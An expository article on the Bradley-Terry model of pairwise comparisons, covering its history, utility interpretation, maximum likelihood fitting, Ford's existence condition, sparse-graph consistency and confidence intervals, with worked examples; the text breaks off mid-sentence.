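# Bradley-Terry preference models: estimating utilities from pairwise comparisons, and when to withhold an estimate

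## How choices between pairs become a utility scale

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model of choices between two options at a time. It gives each option a number, its utility, and converts the difference between two utilities into the probability that someone will choose the first option over the second. In practice, people mostly start with a record of choices and look for the utilities that would make that record most probable. A judge who can't give a wine a score can usually say which of two wines she prefers, and the model builds a scale from such answers. Researchers have used it to rank chess players, journals, universities and wines. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two further uses in machine learning, where developers rank language models by which of two answers people prefer and train reward functions on the same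 kind of judgment.

The formula produces utilities for almost any record of choices, even one too sparse or contradictory to support them. Anyone who uses it therefore needs to know what a utility means and when to withhold it.

### The formula

Write $u_i$ for the utility of option $i$. The model is

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}}.$$

The strength of option $i$ is $e^{u_i}$, so the chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is $i$'s strength divided by the sum of both strengths. For example, an option of strength 3 has a 75% chance of being chosen over an option of strength 1.

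Dividing the probability of choosing $i$ by the probability of choosing $j$ gives the odds, and the logarithm of the odds has a very simple form:

$$\ln \frac{P(i \text{ over } j)}{P(j \text{ over } i)} = u_i - u_j.$$

A utility difference is thus the log of the odds that one option is chosen over the other. Equal utilities mean even odds. A difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, and each further unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. At a difference of 3, the better option is chosen about 95% of the time.

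Only differences between utilities affect the predictions, so adding 10 to every utility changes nothing. Users therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Fang and colleagues list two common ways to do this, which are to make the utilities sum to zero or to set one chosen option's utility to zero. Twenty options form 190 pairs, and in principle each pair could have its own probability. The model describes all 190 probabilities with 19 utility differences. Using so few numbers lets it predict choices between options that nobody has compared, but can also make its predictions badly wrong.

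### Origins

The idea has two independent sources from the late 1920s. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that observers sometimes give different answers when they judge the same pair twice. He proposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression of its quality, that these impressions vary around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at the time. Thurstone defined his scale so that the impressions follow a normal distribution, and he called their spread the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". He later applied the method to the seriousness of criminal offences, as he recalls in *The Measurement of Value*.

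The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had a more practical problem: how to rate chess players in tournaments where some pairs meet more often than others. His paper contains the strength formula above. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, observes that Zermelo simply asserted the formula and then found the playing strengths that made the recorded results most probable, which is the method of maximum likelihood, then in its infancy. Zermelo tried it on the New York tournament of 1924. (Glickman dates the paper to 1928, while many other authors cite it as 1929.)

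Almost nobody followed up on Zermelo's work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, apparently unaware of it, published the same model in 1952, and it is now named after them. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes their advice to base any comparison on the logarithms of the strengths, because these lie on a linear scale. Arpad Elo's chess ratings, which the World Chess Federation adopted in the early 1970s, use the same formula.

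Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry model in a third way in 1959, from his Choice Axiom, which applies to menus of any size. Under the axiom, the choice probabilities for a shortlist are the full-menu probabilities of the options on it, rescaled to sum to one. The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore stays the same whatever else is on offer. For a shortlist of two, the axiom gives the Bradley–Terry formula.

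### Three options, two comparisons

Suppose a person chooses A over B in 8 of 10 choices and B over C in 6 of 10, and never faces A against C. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of utilities that makes these twenty choices most probable. Here it takes one line of arithmetic, because each difference can match its own pair exactly:

$$u_A-u_B=\ln\tfrac{8}{2}=1.39,\qquad u_B-u_C=\ln\tfrac{6}{4}=0.41.$$

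Adding them puts A above C by $\ln 6 = 1.79$. The odds are 6 to 1, so the model predicts that this person would choose A over C 86% of the time. (Had A won all ten choices against B, no finite difference would have fitted best.)

The same estimates look different under different conventions:

| Option | Strength, with C at 1 | Strength, summing to 100 | Utility, with C at 0 | Utility, summing to 0 |
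|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 70.6 | 1.79 | 1.06 |
| B | 1.5 | 17.6 | 0.41 | −0.33 |
| C | 1.0 | 11.8 | 0.00 | −0.73 |

Zermelo used the second column. In Elo points, where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten, A would be about 311 points above C. Every version gives the same predictions.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts Thomas Jech's argument for multiplying the odds along the chain. Suppose A and C each face B. A counts as the winner over C if A beats B and B beats C, C counts as the winner if both results go the other way, and otherwise neither does. With the numbers above, A wins by this rule with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and C with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the odds are 6 to 1 in A's favor. Jech called this the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues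 rightly find that "a little bold", because the rule is sensible but a person could still prefer C to A when comparing the two directly.

### Utilities that vary from choice to choice

With a different noise distribution, Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions gives the Bradley–Terry formula. The momentary utility of option $i$ is $X_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is drawn independently for each option at each choice, and the person takes the option with the higher momentary utility. Economists and psychologists call such a model a random utility model.

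Now give the noise a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that arises as the limit for the largest of many random values. Its defining formula is $P(\varepsilon \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x})$. Writing $s_i = e^{u_i}$ for the strength, the chance that $X_i$ falls below $x$ is $\exp(-s_i e^{-x})$. The person chooses $i$ over $j$ whenever $X_j$ falls below $X_i$. To get the total probability, take each possible value $x$ of $X_i$, multiply its density by the chance that $X_j$ is lower, and add up:

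$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} s_i e^{-x} e^{-s_i e^{-x}}\, e^{-s_j e^{-x}}\,dx = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

The two exponentials combine, so the integrand is $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$ times the density of a single Gumbel variable of strength $s_i+s_j$. That density integrates to one, so the integral equals $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$.

Replacing the Gumbel noise with normal noise gives a Thurstonian model. Hamilton and colleagues report Thompson and Singh's rationale for each type of noise. Suppose a sensation arises from many small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution tends to the normal. If it is the largest of them, its distribution tends to the Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus.

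Choices between pairs provide little evidence for one story over the other. In the simplest Thurstonian model, Case V, every option has the same spread and the fluctuations are uncorrelated. Proportions of 80% and 60% then correspond to 0.84 and 0.25 standard deviations on the normal curve. These add to 1.09, so the predicted share choosing A over C is 86.3%, compared with 85.7% under Bradley–Terry. Even if the first two proportions were known exactly, it would take roughly 13,000 choices between A and C for that gap to reach two standard errors.

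Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other, unusual noise distributions also reproduce the Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs exactly. Only the Gumbel distribution remains possible if people also choose from sets of three and those choices obey Luce's axiom. A good fit to paired choices is therefore no evidence that anyone's utilities include Gumbel noise.

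Yellott also found a plausible condition that, among Thurstone's models, only those with Gumbel noise satisfy. When someone chooses a cup of coffee, tea or milk, the overall chance of choosing coffee should not change if each cup is replaced by the same number of identical cups.

### The case for this formula

Two mathematical properties give reasons to use the model that do not depend on any story about momentary impressions.

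The first concerns win counts. Once the schedule of comparisons is known, each option's total number of wins holds everything the data can tell the model about the utilities; in statistical terms, the totals are sufficient statistics. Hamilton and colleagues give the proof, due to Bühlmann and Huber, that the implication also runs the other way. Take a record in which A once beat B, B once beat C and C once beat A, and reverse those three results. Every option's total is unchanged. If totals are all that matters, the two records must be equally probable, so

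$$P(A \text{ over } B)\,P(B \text{ over } C)\,P(C \text{ over } A) = P(B \text{ over } A)\,P(C \text{ over } B)\,P(A \text{ over } C).$$

Taking logarithms shows that the log-odds around the triangle sum to zero. If this holds for every triangle, each log-odds must be the difference between two numbers, one per option, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Requiring win totals to suffice therefore means choosing this model.

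The maximum likelihood estimate makes each option's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. In the three-option example, A has 8 wins, B has 2 + 6 = 8 and C has 4. A's utility is 1.39 higher than B's despite their equal wins, because A won eight of ten comparisons and B won eight of twenty. Win totals therefore need to be interpreted alongside how often each pair was compared. When every pair is compared equally often, ranking by wins gives the same order as ranking by utility, as Zermelo proved.

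The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, because it implies strong stochastic transitivity, a demanding form of consistency across pairs. As a result, a person whose choices run in a circle can get the same utilities as a person whose choices run in the opposite direction.

The second property is that, of all the probability tables with the same mean scores, the Bradley–Terry table has the greatest entropy, so it adds the least structure beyond those scores. Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of outcomes is, and an option's mean score is its expected number of wins when every pair meets once. Many tables can share the same mean scores. In the example, the model's table is 80% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 86% for A over C. Changing these to 90%, 70% and 76% leaves each option's mean score unchanged.

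Aldous and Kolesnik (2018), in *To stay discovered*, give a short derivation, which they credit to Harry Joe. Maximise the entropy with one Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each option's mean score, set the derivative to zero, and the condition that drops out is

$$\ln \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j.$$

The Bradley-Terry model has been compared to the Gaussian distribution as a natural default when one knows a summary of the data and little else. For the Gaussian, that summary is the set of covariances.

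This argument supports the model as a default, but it is not evidence about how people choose. Hamilton and colleagues note that Luce himself doubted that maximum entropy had much to do with choice. Aldous and Kolesnik show that the model can reproduce essentially any possible set of mean scores, and so can a rival model that uses a Cauchy curve. A test of the model therefore has to look at individual pairs, not just win totals.

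### What the zero and the unit mean

The zero of the scale is a convention, so the sign of a utility has no meaning by itself. B's −0.33 in the table does not mean that B is harmful or unwanted. Saying that one option has "twice the utility" of another is also meaningless, because shifting the zero changes the ratio. If the utilities of all options are set to sum to zero, adding a very unpopular fourth option would raise the other three utilities, even though nobody's opinion of those three had changed.

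The unit is harder to see, and it matters more. Suppose a person really does have some underlying values $v_i$, with Gumbel noise whose scale is $b$. The choices then reveal only

$$u_i - u_j = \frac{v_i - v_j}{b}.$$

If the noise in a person's choices doubles, every estimated utility difference halves, because the scale measures differences by how consistently the person chooses. A large difference may therefore mean that the person cares a great deal or that the comparison is easy to make.

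A small advantage that everyone notices can therefore produce a larger utility difference than a large advantage that people dispute. If two envelopes hold the same amount of cash except for one extra coin in the second, perhaps 99% of people's choices will go to the second, which gives a utility difference of $\ln 99 = 4.6$. If people choose between emigrating and staying at home and split 70–30, the difference is 0.85, yet few of them would say that the coin matters five times as much.

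Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, illustrated this problem with handwriting specimens. In one example, judges agree closely about specimens A and B but disagree widely about C. B and C have the same average quality, which is higher than A's. Yet he expected judges to prefer B to A perhaps 90 or 95% of the time and C to A only 70 or 80%. A Bradley–Terry scale would therefore place B 2.2 to 2.9 above A and C only 0.8 to 1.4 above A, even though the two gaps in average quality are equal.

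In his other case the reverse happens. Disagreement grows by half from A to B and by half again from B to C, and judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. Equal percentages suggest equal gaps, but on the spreads he assumed the gap from B to C is one and a half times the gap from A to B. (His printed formula has the fraction upside down.)

Utility scales fitted to two different people are not directly comparable. Suppose Ann chooses A over B 80% of the time and Ben does so 95% of the time, so that their utility differences are 1.39 and 2.94. Ben may feel more strongly about A, or he may just choose more consistently, and an analyst cannot tell which from the paired choices alone. Comparing the two differences requires a further assumption, for instance that both people's utilities are equally noisy, or that some gap between two options matters equally to both. Comparing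 their utility levels also requires a common zero.

Pooling a group's choices creates another ambiguity. An 80% share for A could come from a hundred people who each choose A 80% of the time, or from eighty who always choose A and twenty who never do, and the estimated utility difference is 1.39 in both cases. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group like a single observer, provided the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudice. That condition excludes many of the questions on which one would want to measure a group's values.

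Critics thought the whole procedure illegitimate. The psychologist S. S. Stevens called the use of variability to equalise units "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales", where the rope is an assumption about the shape of the noise. Random utility theorists reply that this assumption can be tested and may fail. Thurstone wrote in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that the normal curve "is not blindly assumed. It is tested for."

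Adams and Messick (1957), in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, made the reply precise for a related method in which people sort items into ordered categories. One item's distribution can always be stretched into a normal curve, but stretching several items' distributions into normal curves on the same scale is usually impossible, so the assumption that they are all normal can be tested. They also showed that without any assumption about shape, every set of data fits and the data determine only the order of the category boundaries, so the distances between boundaries depend on the shape assumed.

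Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* gives a way to estimate unequal spreads and a criterion for deciding when assuming equal spreads is good enough. Estimating the spreads takes more data. By his count, it requires at least four specimens and all six pairs, and that minimum leaves no data to check the fit.

The reply works well against the first handwriting case. If B and C split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model requires both to beat A equally often, so rates of 90% and 75% would quickly expose the error. The reply is much weaker against the second case. On Thurstone's own spreads, judges would prefer C to A 84.5% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two 71% pairs predicts 85.8%. Telling those rates apart would take about three thousand comparisons of C with A, even though the scale gets one of its gaps wrong by half relative to the other. And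 even if the model fits perfectly, the scale's unit is still choice noise. Theorists can show that choice noise is a coherent measure of distance, but choices between pairs don't establish that this distance reflects how much something matters.

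## When the data determine a utility at all

Fitting the three-option example took one line of arithmetic because nobody compared A with C. When the compared pairs form a loop, the observed log-odds rarely sum to zero around it, so no set of utilities matches them all exactly and the fit has to be a compromise. For some datasets no finite set of utilities fits best, and for others many sets tie for the best fit.

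### The likelihood and the score equation

Assume that, given the utilities, each choice is independent of the others. The probability of a whole record is then the product of the probabilities of its single choices. As a function of the utilities, this product is the likelihood. For the twenty choices among A, B and C it is

$$\left(\frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B}\right)^{8}\left(\frac{s_B}{s_A+s_B}\right)^{2}\left(\frac{s_B}{s_B+s_C}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{s_C}{s_B+s_C}\right)^{4},$$

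where $s_i=e^{u_i}$ is the strength of option $i$. Equal strengths give this record a probability of about one in a million. Strengths of 6, 1.5 and 1 make it 8.4 times as probable, and no other ratios do better.

The logarithm is easier to handle. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of times $i$ beat $j$, and $n_{ij}$ for the number of times they met. The log-likelihood is

$$\ell(u)=\sum_{i\ne j} w_{ij}\left[u_i-\ln\left(e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}\right)\right].$$

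Now raise $u_i$ slightly. If $p$ is the chance that $i$ wins a given comparison, each comparison that $i$ won adds $1-p$ to the slope and each one it lost adds $-p$. The total slope is therefore $i$'s wins minus its expected wins. At the peak all these slopes are zero, which gives one score equation per option:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j n_{ij}\,\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

In the example, B's expected wins are 10 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 8, which matches the observed number. Because the log-likelihood is concave, any finite utilities that satisfy every score equation are a maximum likelihood estimate.

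### Fitting by hand

Zermelo solved the score equations by pulling $s_i$ out of the right-hand side:

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j n_{ij}/(s_i+s_j)}.$$

Strengths still appear on both sides, so the method is to guess them, compute the right-hand side, and use the results as the next guess. Start with every strength at 1. A has 8 wins in 10 comparisons, all with B, so its new strength is 8/(10/2) = 1.6. B's is 8/(10/2 + 10/2) = 0.8, and C's is 4/(10/2) = 0.8. In the second round, A's strength becomes 8/(10/2.4) = 1.92, B's becomes 8/(10/2.4 + 10/1.6) = 0.77, and C's becomes 4/(10/1.6) = 0.64.

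| Round | Odds, A over B | Odds, B over C | Odds, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| 14 | 3.98 | 1.50 | 5.95 |
| Limit | 4.00 | 1.50 | 6.00 |

If a unique finite estimate exists, the rule reaches it from any positive starting values, and the likelihood rises along the way. Hunter's *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (2004) uses minorization–maximization (MM) as a general technique for deriving such rules. The term $-\ln(s_i+s_j)$ in the log-likelihood ties two strengths together. An MM algorithm replaces it with a straight line that touches it at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else. The replacement can then be maximized separately for each strength, with a simple formula. Since the replacement never exceeds the true log-likelihood, a step that raises the replacement must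 raise the log-likelihood too. For the Bradley–Terry model the resulting formula is the same as Zermelo's, so it is no faster, as Newman notes in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022).

Newman's own rule rearranges the score equation differently:

$$s_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,s_j/(s_i+s_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(s_i+s_j)}.$$

In the example, this method reaches the exact answer in the second round if A, B and C are updated in turn, each using the latest values. If all three are updated simultaneously, the odds of A over B alternate between 6 and 2.67 forever. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) prove in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that this can happen, and that one-at-a-time updating always converges if it starts close enough to the answer.

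### Gaps that no amount of data can fill

A convention such as the sum-to-zero rule fixes the constant that one can add to every utility. Any linear rule that fixes this constant will work. Setting $u_A=u_B$ does not fix it, and also assumes that the person is indifferent between A and B. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition for an estimate to exist is the same under every rule that fixes the constant. Fang and colleagues report that the sum-to-zero rule is recommended because it gives the estimates the smallest variance.

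A more serious problem arises when the comparison graph splits into separate parts. Suppose the person also chooses E over F in 7 of 10 choices but never faces E or F against A, B or C. Adding 5 to the utilities of both E and F leaves the predicted probability of every observed comparison unchanged, so the gap between the two parts could be anything. The sum-to-zero rule removes only one of the two free constants. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) stress in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that more choices within each part would not determine the gap, however many there were. Software may still print all five utilities in a single column, but with Zermelo's rule the printed gap between the parts depends on the starting values.

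Reward models for language models are an extreme case of this problem. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so the graph has a separate piece for each prompt. Fang and colleagues consider this harmless when one shared function of the text assigns all the utilities, because comparisons in one piece then help estimate utilities in the others. But adding a different constant to the utilities for each prompt would leave the likelihood unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine whether an answer to one prompt has a higher utility than an answer to another. Any comparison across prompts depends on the form of the function.

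### A connected graph with infinite estimates

Now drop E and F, and let a new option D beat A in 5 of 5 choices and meet no one else. The graph is connected, since D links to A, A to B and B to C. Even so, D has no finite utility. Its score equation requires

$$5=5\,\frac{s_D}{s_D+s_A},$$

and the right-hand side is below 5 for every finite $s_D$. The five choices have a combined probability of 0.03 if D and A have equal utilities, 0.53 if D is 2 units ahead, and 0.97 if it is 5 ahead. The likelihood keeps rising with the gap and never reaches a peak.

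Zermelo's rule makes the failure easy to miss. For D it reduces to "new strength = $s_D+s_A$", so D's utility lead over A grows in every round, but by less each time. The gap is about 7 after a thousand rounds and about 14 after a million, so the gap a program reports reflects only its stopping rule. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, remark that when a fitting program reaches its limit on rounds, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist.

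An infinite estimate can result from a moderate preference. Someone who chooses D over A with probability 75% has a 24% chance of choosing D in all five of five comparisons.

L. R. Ford Jr. published the exact condition in 1957. A unique finite estimate exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the options into two non-empty groups, some option in each group has beaten some option in the other at least once. The example fails this condition when D is split from A, B and C, because none of those three ever beat D.

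The condition is necessary because no finite utilities can satisfy the score equations if one group won every comparison with the other. *Moment Estimation in Paired Comparison Models with a Growing Number of Subjects* (2026) proves this by adding up the score equations of the winning group. Each comparison inside the group contributes one actual win and one expected win, which cancel. The remaining equation sets the number of comparisons between the two groups equal to the sum of the winners' probabilities of winning them. This holds only if every one of those probabilities is 1, but finite utilities always give probabilities below 1.

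The condition is also sufficient. If the utilities move apart in any direction, one group ends up far above the other. Under Ford's condition, some member of the lower group once beat a member of the upper group, and the model now gives that choice a probability close to zero. The likelihood therefore falls toward zero in every such direction, so its maximum is at finite utilities.

Twenty options allow 524,287 different splits, but nobody has to check them one by one. An equivalent condition is that a chain of wins leads from every option to every other, and a standard algorithm tests all the chains in roughly $n^3$ steps. Butler and Whelan use the chains to sort pairs when the condition fails:

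- If chains run both ways between two options, the model gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- If a chain runs only from the first option to the second, the fitted probability that the first wins is exactly 1.
- If no chain runs either way, the probability is arbitrary, and every value from 0 to 1 fits equally well.

A, B and C have chains of wins in both directions, because B beat A twice and C beat B four times. The data therefore determine their utilities once D's five wins are set aside. D has a chain to C through A and B, so the fitted probability that D beats C is 1, although the two never met. If we added an option G that beat A in 3 of 3 choices and met no other option, the order of D and G would be undetermined, even though the comparison graph would connect them. A prior would make all these estimates finite, but the data would still contain no evidence about which of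 D and G has the higher utility.

Perfectly consistent choices fail Ford's condition. If someone ranks twenty options and follows that ranking through all 190 pairs, they never choose anything over the favorite, so the model has no finite utilities for them, even though their order is clear. Twenty choices can be enough to pass. If each option beats the next one around a circle, a chain of wins leads from every option to every other, and the estimate exists and is unique, but it makes all twenty utilities equal. Passing the condition is therefore very weak evidence that the utilities are accurate.

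### How many comparisons it takes

Planners can check Ford's condition only after the choices are in, so they need to know beforehand how many comparisons are likely to satisfy it. Theorists usually study schedules in which each pair of $n$ options is compared with the same probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. An option then has no comparisons with probability about $e^{-np}$, and the expected number of such options is about $ne^{-np}$. This number approaches zero as $n$ grows only if $p$ exceeds $(\log n)/n$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. For large $n$, the graph is almost certainly connected if $p$ is above this threshold, and some options almost certainly have no comparisons if $p$ is below it.

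As the number of options grows from twenty to a thousand, the threshold falls from 15% of pairs to 0.7%. The number of comparisons per option rises only with $\log n$, from 3 to 7, so the total number of comparisons grows like $\frac{1}{2}n\log n$, far more slowly than the number of pairs.

Ford's condition requires somewhat more than connection. If every choice is a coin flip, each of an option's comparisons has an even chance of being a loss, so the option has no losses with probability about $e^{-np/2}$. The same argument as before then gives a threshold of $2(\log n)/n$, twice the threshold for connection. Differences in utility raise the threshold further, because a strong option loses less often. Results of the form "$p$ must be of order $(\log n)/n$" do not specify this constant factor.

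Existence also doesn't guarantee uniform consistency, where the largest error in any utility difference shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Simons and Yao proved uniform consistency in 1999 for schedules that compare every pair. Han, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic theory of sparse Bradley–Terry model*, lowered the required share of pairs to about $(\log n)^3/n$, and later work lowered it to the order of $(\log n)/n$.

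Real schedules are rarely so even. Popular options meet often, and clusters of similar options meet mainly each other. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove uniform consistency without requiring balance. Their result concerns the estimated gap between any two options $i$ and $j$. With high probability its error is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{R_{ij}\log n}+\frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

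$R_{ij}$ is the electrical resistance between $i$ and $j$ in a network where each comparison is a one-ohm resistor connecting the two options compared. Ten comparisons of A with B and ten of B with C give 0.1 ohm for each link and 0.2 ohm from A to C. Extra routes between two options lower the resistance. In a well-connected graph where each pair is compared at most once, $R_{ij}$ is close to $1/d_i+1/d_j$, where $d_i$ is the number of comparisons involving $i$.

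The quantity $\lambda_2$, the spectral gap or algebraic connectivity, measures how well connected the graph is as a whole. It is zero if the graph falls into separate parts and small if only a few comparisons join two large parts. *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that $\lambda_2$ also largely determines how fast Zermelo's rule converges. The error bound shrinks to zero if $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$ and the true utilities stay within a fixed range. For random schedules with unequal probabilities, it is enough that $n$ times the smallest probability grows faster than $(\log n)^2$, even if some pairs meet far more often than others.

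The second term matters even for options with many comparisons. In an example from Han and colleagues, two options each meet all the others $L$ times, while the others meet only those two. The two options have true utilities of $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 2$, and the rest have zero. More opponents reduce the random error in the estimated gap between the two, but for large $L$ the estimate overstates that gap by about $3/(4L)$, however many opponents there are. Each opponent's utility is estimated from only $2L$ choices, and errors in those estimates affect the estimated gap.

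The estimates can also converge slowly. In one simulation, Han and colleagues drew true utilities between −1.5 and 1.5, so no true gap could exceed 3. With 2,048 options and about 34 comparisons each, the largest error in any gap averaged 4.08. With 16,384 options and about 96 comparisons each, it was still 2.31, which makes the odds wrong by a factor of ten. That is the worst error among 134 million pairs. Typical errors were much smaller, about 0.34 among a set of twenty options in a run with 8,192. But extreme errors collect at the top of a long ranking, so they matter to anyone who uses the ranking to pick the top options.

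With twenty options and fifty answers, the estimate usually won't exist, even though fifty answers can cover 50 of the 190 pairs and the connectivity threshold is only about 28. Suppose every option appears in exactly five comparisons and each choice is a coin flip. An option has a 1/32 chance of winning all five and the same chance of losing all five, so on average 20 × 2/32 = 1.25 options have a one-sided record. Roughly seven in ten datasets contain at least one such option, which is enough to violate Ford's condition. If the fifty pairs are drawn at random, some options get only two or three comparisons, and the failure rate rises to about nine in ten.

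If choices are coin flips, doubling the data to ten comparisons per option, or a hundred answers in total, cuts the failure rate to about 4%. Real preferences usually make failure more likely, because options near the top or bottom of the scale are more likely to win or lose every comparison. An option that wins 80% of the time, for example, has an 11% chance of winning ten in a row.

Bong and Rinaldo show that, for a finite number $n$ of options, the chance that Ford's condition fails is at most $2/\sqrt{n}$ if the data carry enough information about even the least certain combination of utilities. This bound is too loose for planning with twenty options. It requires at least 228 answers, even with equal utilities and a perfectly even schedule, and then only limits the chance of failure to 45%. The actual chance of failure with about that many coin-flip choices is around five in a million.

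All these results assume that the schedule does not depend on the answers, so they do not cover adaptive scheduling. They also let the number of options grow or, in Bong and Rinaldo's case, give useful bounds only when that number is large. With the number of options fixed at twenty, the estimates converge to the true utilities if the graph is connected and the number of choices on every compared pair keeps growing. One choice on each of fifty pairs is far from that limit.

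## How intervals are computed and checked

Even when a maximum likelihood estimate exists, the estimated utilities would probably change somewhat if the same person answered the same questions again. An interval describes how large this random variation is likely to be. Its width depends on how many comparisons link two options and on how evenly the choices split.

### From one pair to a network

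Suppose a person compares two options $n$ times and chooses the first with probability $p$. Over repeated runs of $n$ choices, the number of wins has variance $np(1-p)$. One extra win raises the winning share by $1/n$, and the log-odds change by about $1/[p(1-p)]$ per unit of share, so one extra win moves the estimated utility difference by about $1/[np(1-p)]$. Multiplying the variance of the wins by the square of that step gives

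$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat u_i-\hat u_j)\approx\frac{np(1-p)}{[np(1-p)]^2}=\frac{1}{np(1-p)}.$$

The quantity $np(1-p)$ is the pair's information, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. The true $p$ is unknown, so analysts use its estimate instead.

In the running example, A won 8 of 10 choices against B. The information is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the estimated utility gap between A and B has a variance of 1/1.6 = 0.625 and a standard error of 0.79. B won 6 of 10 against C, so the information is 2.4, and the gap between B and C has a variance of 0.417 and a standard error of 0.65. The estimated gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps. Their errors are independent, so the variances add to 1.042 and the standard error is 1.02.

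A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For A and C, it runs from −0.21 to 3.79. The model predicts an 86% chance of choosing A over C, but this interval corresponds to a chance anywhere between 45% and 98%.

If the person also makes ten direct choices between A and C, and these split in the predicted proportion, they provide information of about 1.22. Information from separate routes adds, so combining this with the 1/1.042 = 0.96 from the route through B gives 2.18. The standard error falls to 0.68, and the interval becomes 0.47 to 3.12. The new choices also reduce the standard error for the comparison between A and B from 0.79 to 0.64, because they create a second route between A and B through C.

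The electrical resistances in Han and colleagues' error bound combine in the same way. That bound treats each comparison as a one-ohm resistor. They also show that the variance of a utility difference is approximately the resistance between the two options if each compared pair is instead a resistor of $1/[np(1-p)]$ ohms, where $n$ is the number of times the pair was compared and $p$ is the probability that a given one of the two wins. A single comparison then has a resistance of 4 ohms if the options are evenly matched, and about 21 ohms if one of them wins 95% of the time.

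For a network with many loops, software does the calculation with a matrix $L$. Each off-diagonal entry is minus the information on that pair, and each diagonal entry is the option's total information. With $x$ as the vector that has 1 for option $i$, −1 for option $j$ and 0 elsewhere,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat u_i-\hat u_j)\approx x^{\top}L^{\dagger}x,$$

where $L^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which replaces the ordinary inverse because adding a constant to every utility changes nothing.

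The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, so the interval also requires the estimation error to be roughly normal. Han and colleagues prove this for large networks when the spectral gap $\lambda_2$ is large enough that $\lambda_2^2R_{ij}$ grows faster than $(\log n)^4$, where $n$ is now the number of options. Their theorem applies to pairs named in advance, not to a pair chosen afterwards because its estimated difference in utility looks large.

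These formulas give a minimum interval width before anyone collects data. In the fifty-answer schedule, each of the twenty options appears in five comparisons. Since $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 1/4, the variance of the estimated gap between two options that were never compared directly is at least 4 × (1/5 + 1/5) = 1.6. The interval is therefore at least ±2.5, and it excludes zero only if the estimated gap corresponds to a choice probability above 92%. Narrowing every interval to ±0.5 would take about 1,200 answers, even if the schedule compared all pairs equally often and every choice probability were close to 1/2.

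### Near-unanimous pairs

Suppose a person chooses X over Y in 99 of 100 comparisons and Z over Y in 98 of 100, but never compares X with Z. The estimated utility gap between X and Z is $\ln 99-\ln 49=0.70$, so the model predicts that the person would choose X over Z 67% of the time. If X had lost one more comparison, the prediction would be 50%. If X had won all 100, the estimated gap would be infinite.

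By the information formula, a comparison with a 99% winner carries $p(1-p)=0.0099$, which is 4% of the information in an even comparison. The variance of the gap is 1/0.99 + 1/1.96 = 1.52, so the interval runs from −1.71 to 3.12. Three direct choices between X and Z would carry about as much information as all 200 choices involving Y. Y is a poor intermediary because it loses to both options almost every time, so the comparison of X with Z depends on one or two rare choices.

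Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study the same probabilities in a different setting. They imagine two preference models trained on one dataset, in which X beats Y 99% of the time and Y beats Z 2% of the time. Through accidents of training, one model learns 99.99% for X over Y and the other learns 98.01%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the first then predicts that X beats Z 99.5% of the time, and the second predicts 50%. (The paper prints 0.96 for the first figure, but its own equation gives 0.995.)

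They measure sensitivity by how fast one predicted probability changes with another. For the Bradley–Terry model their expression equals

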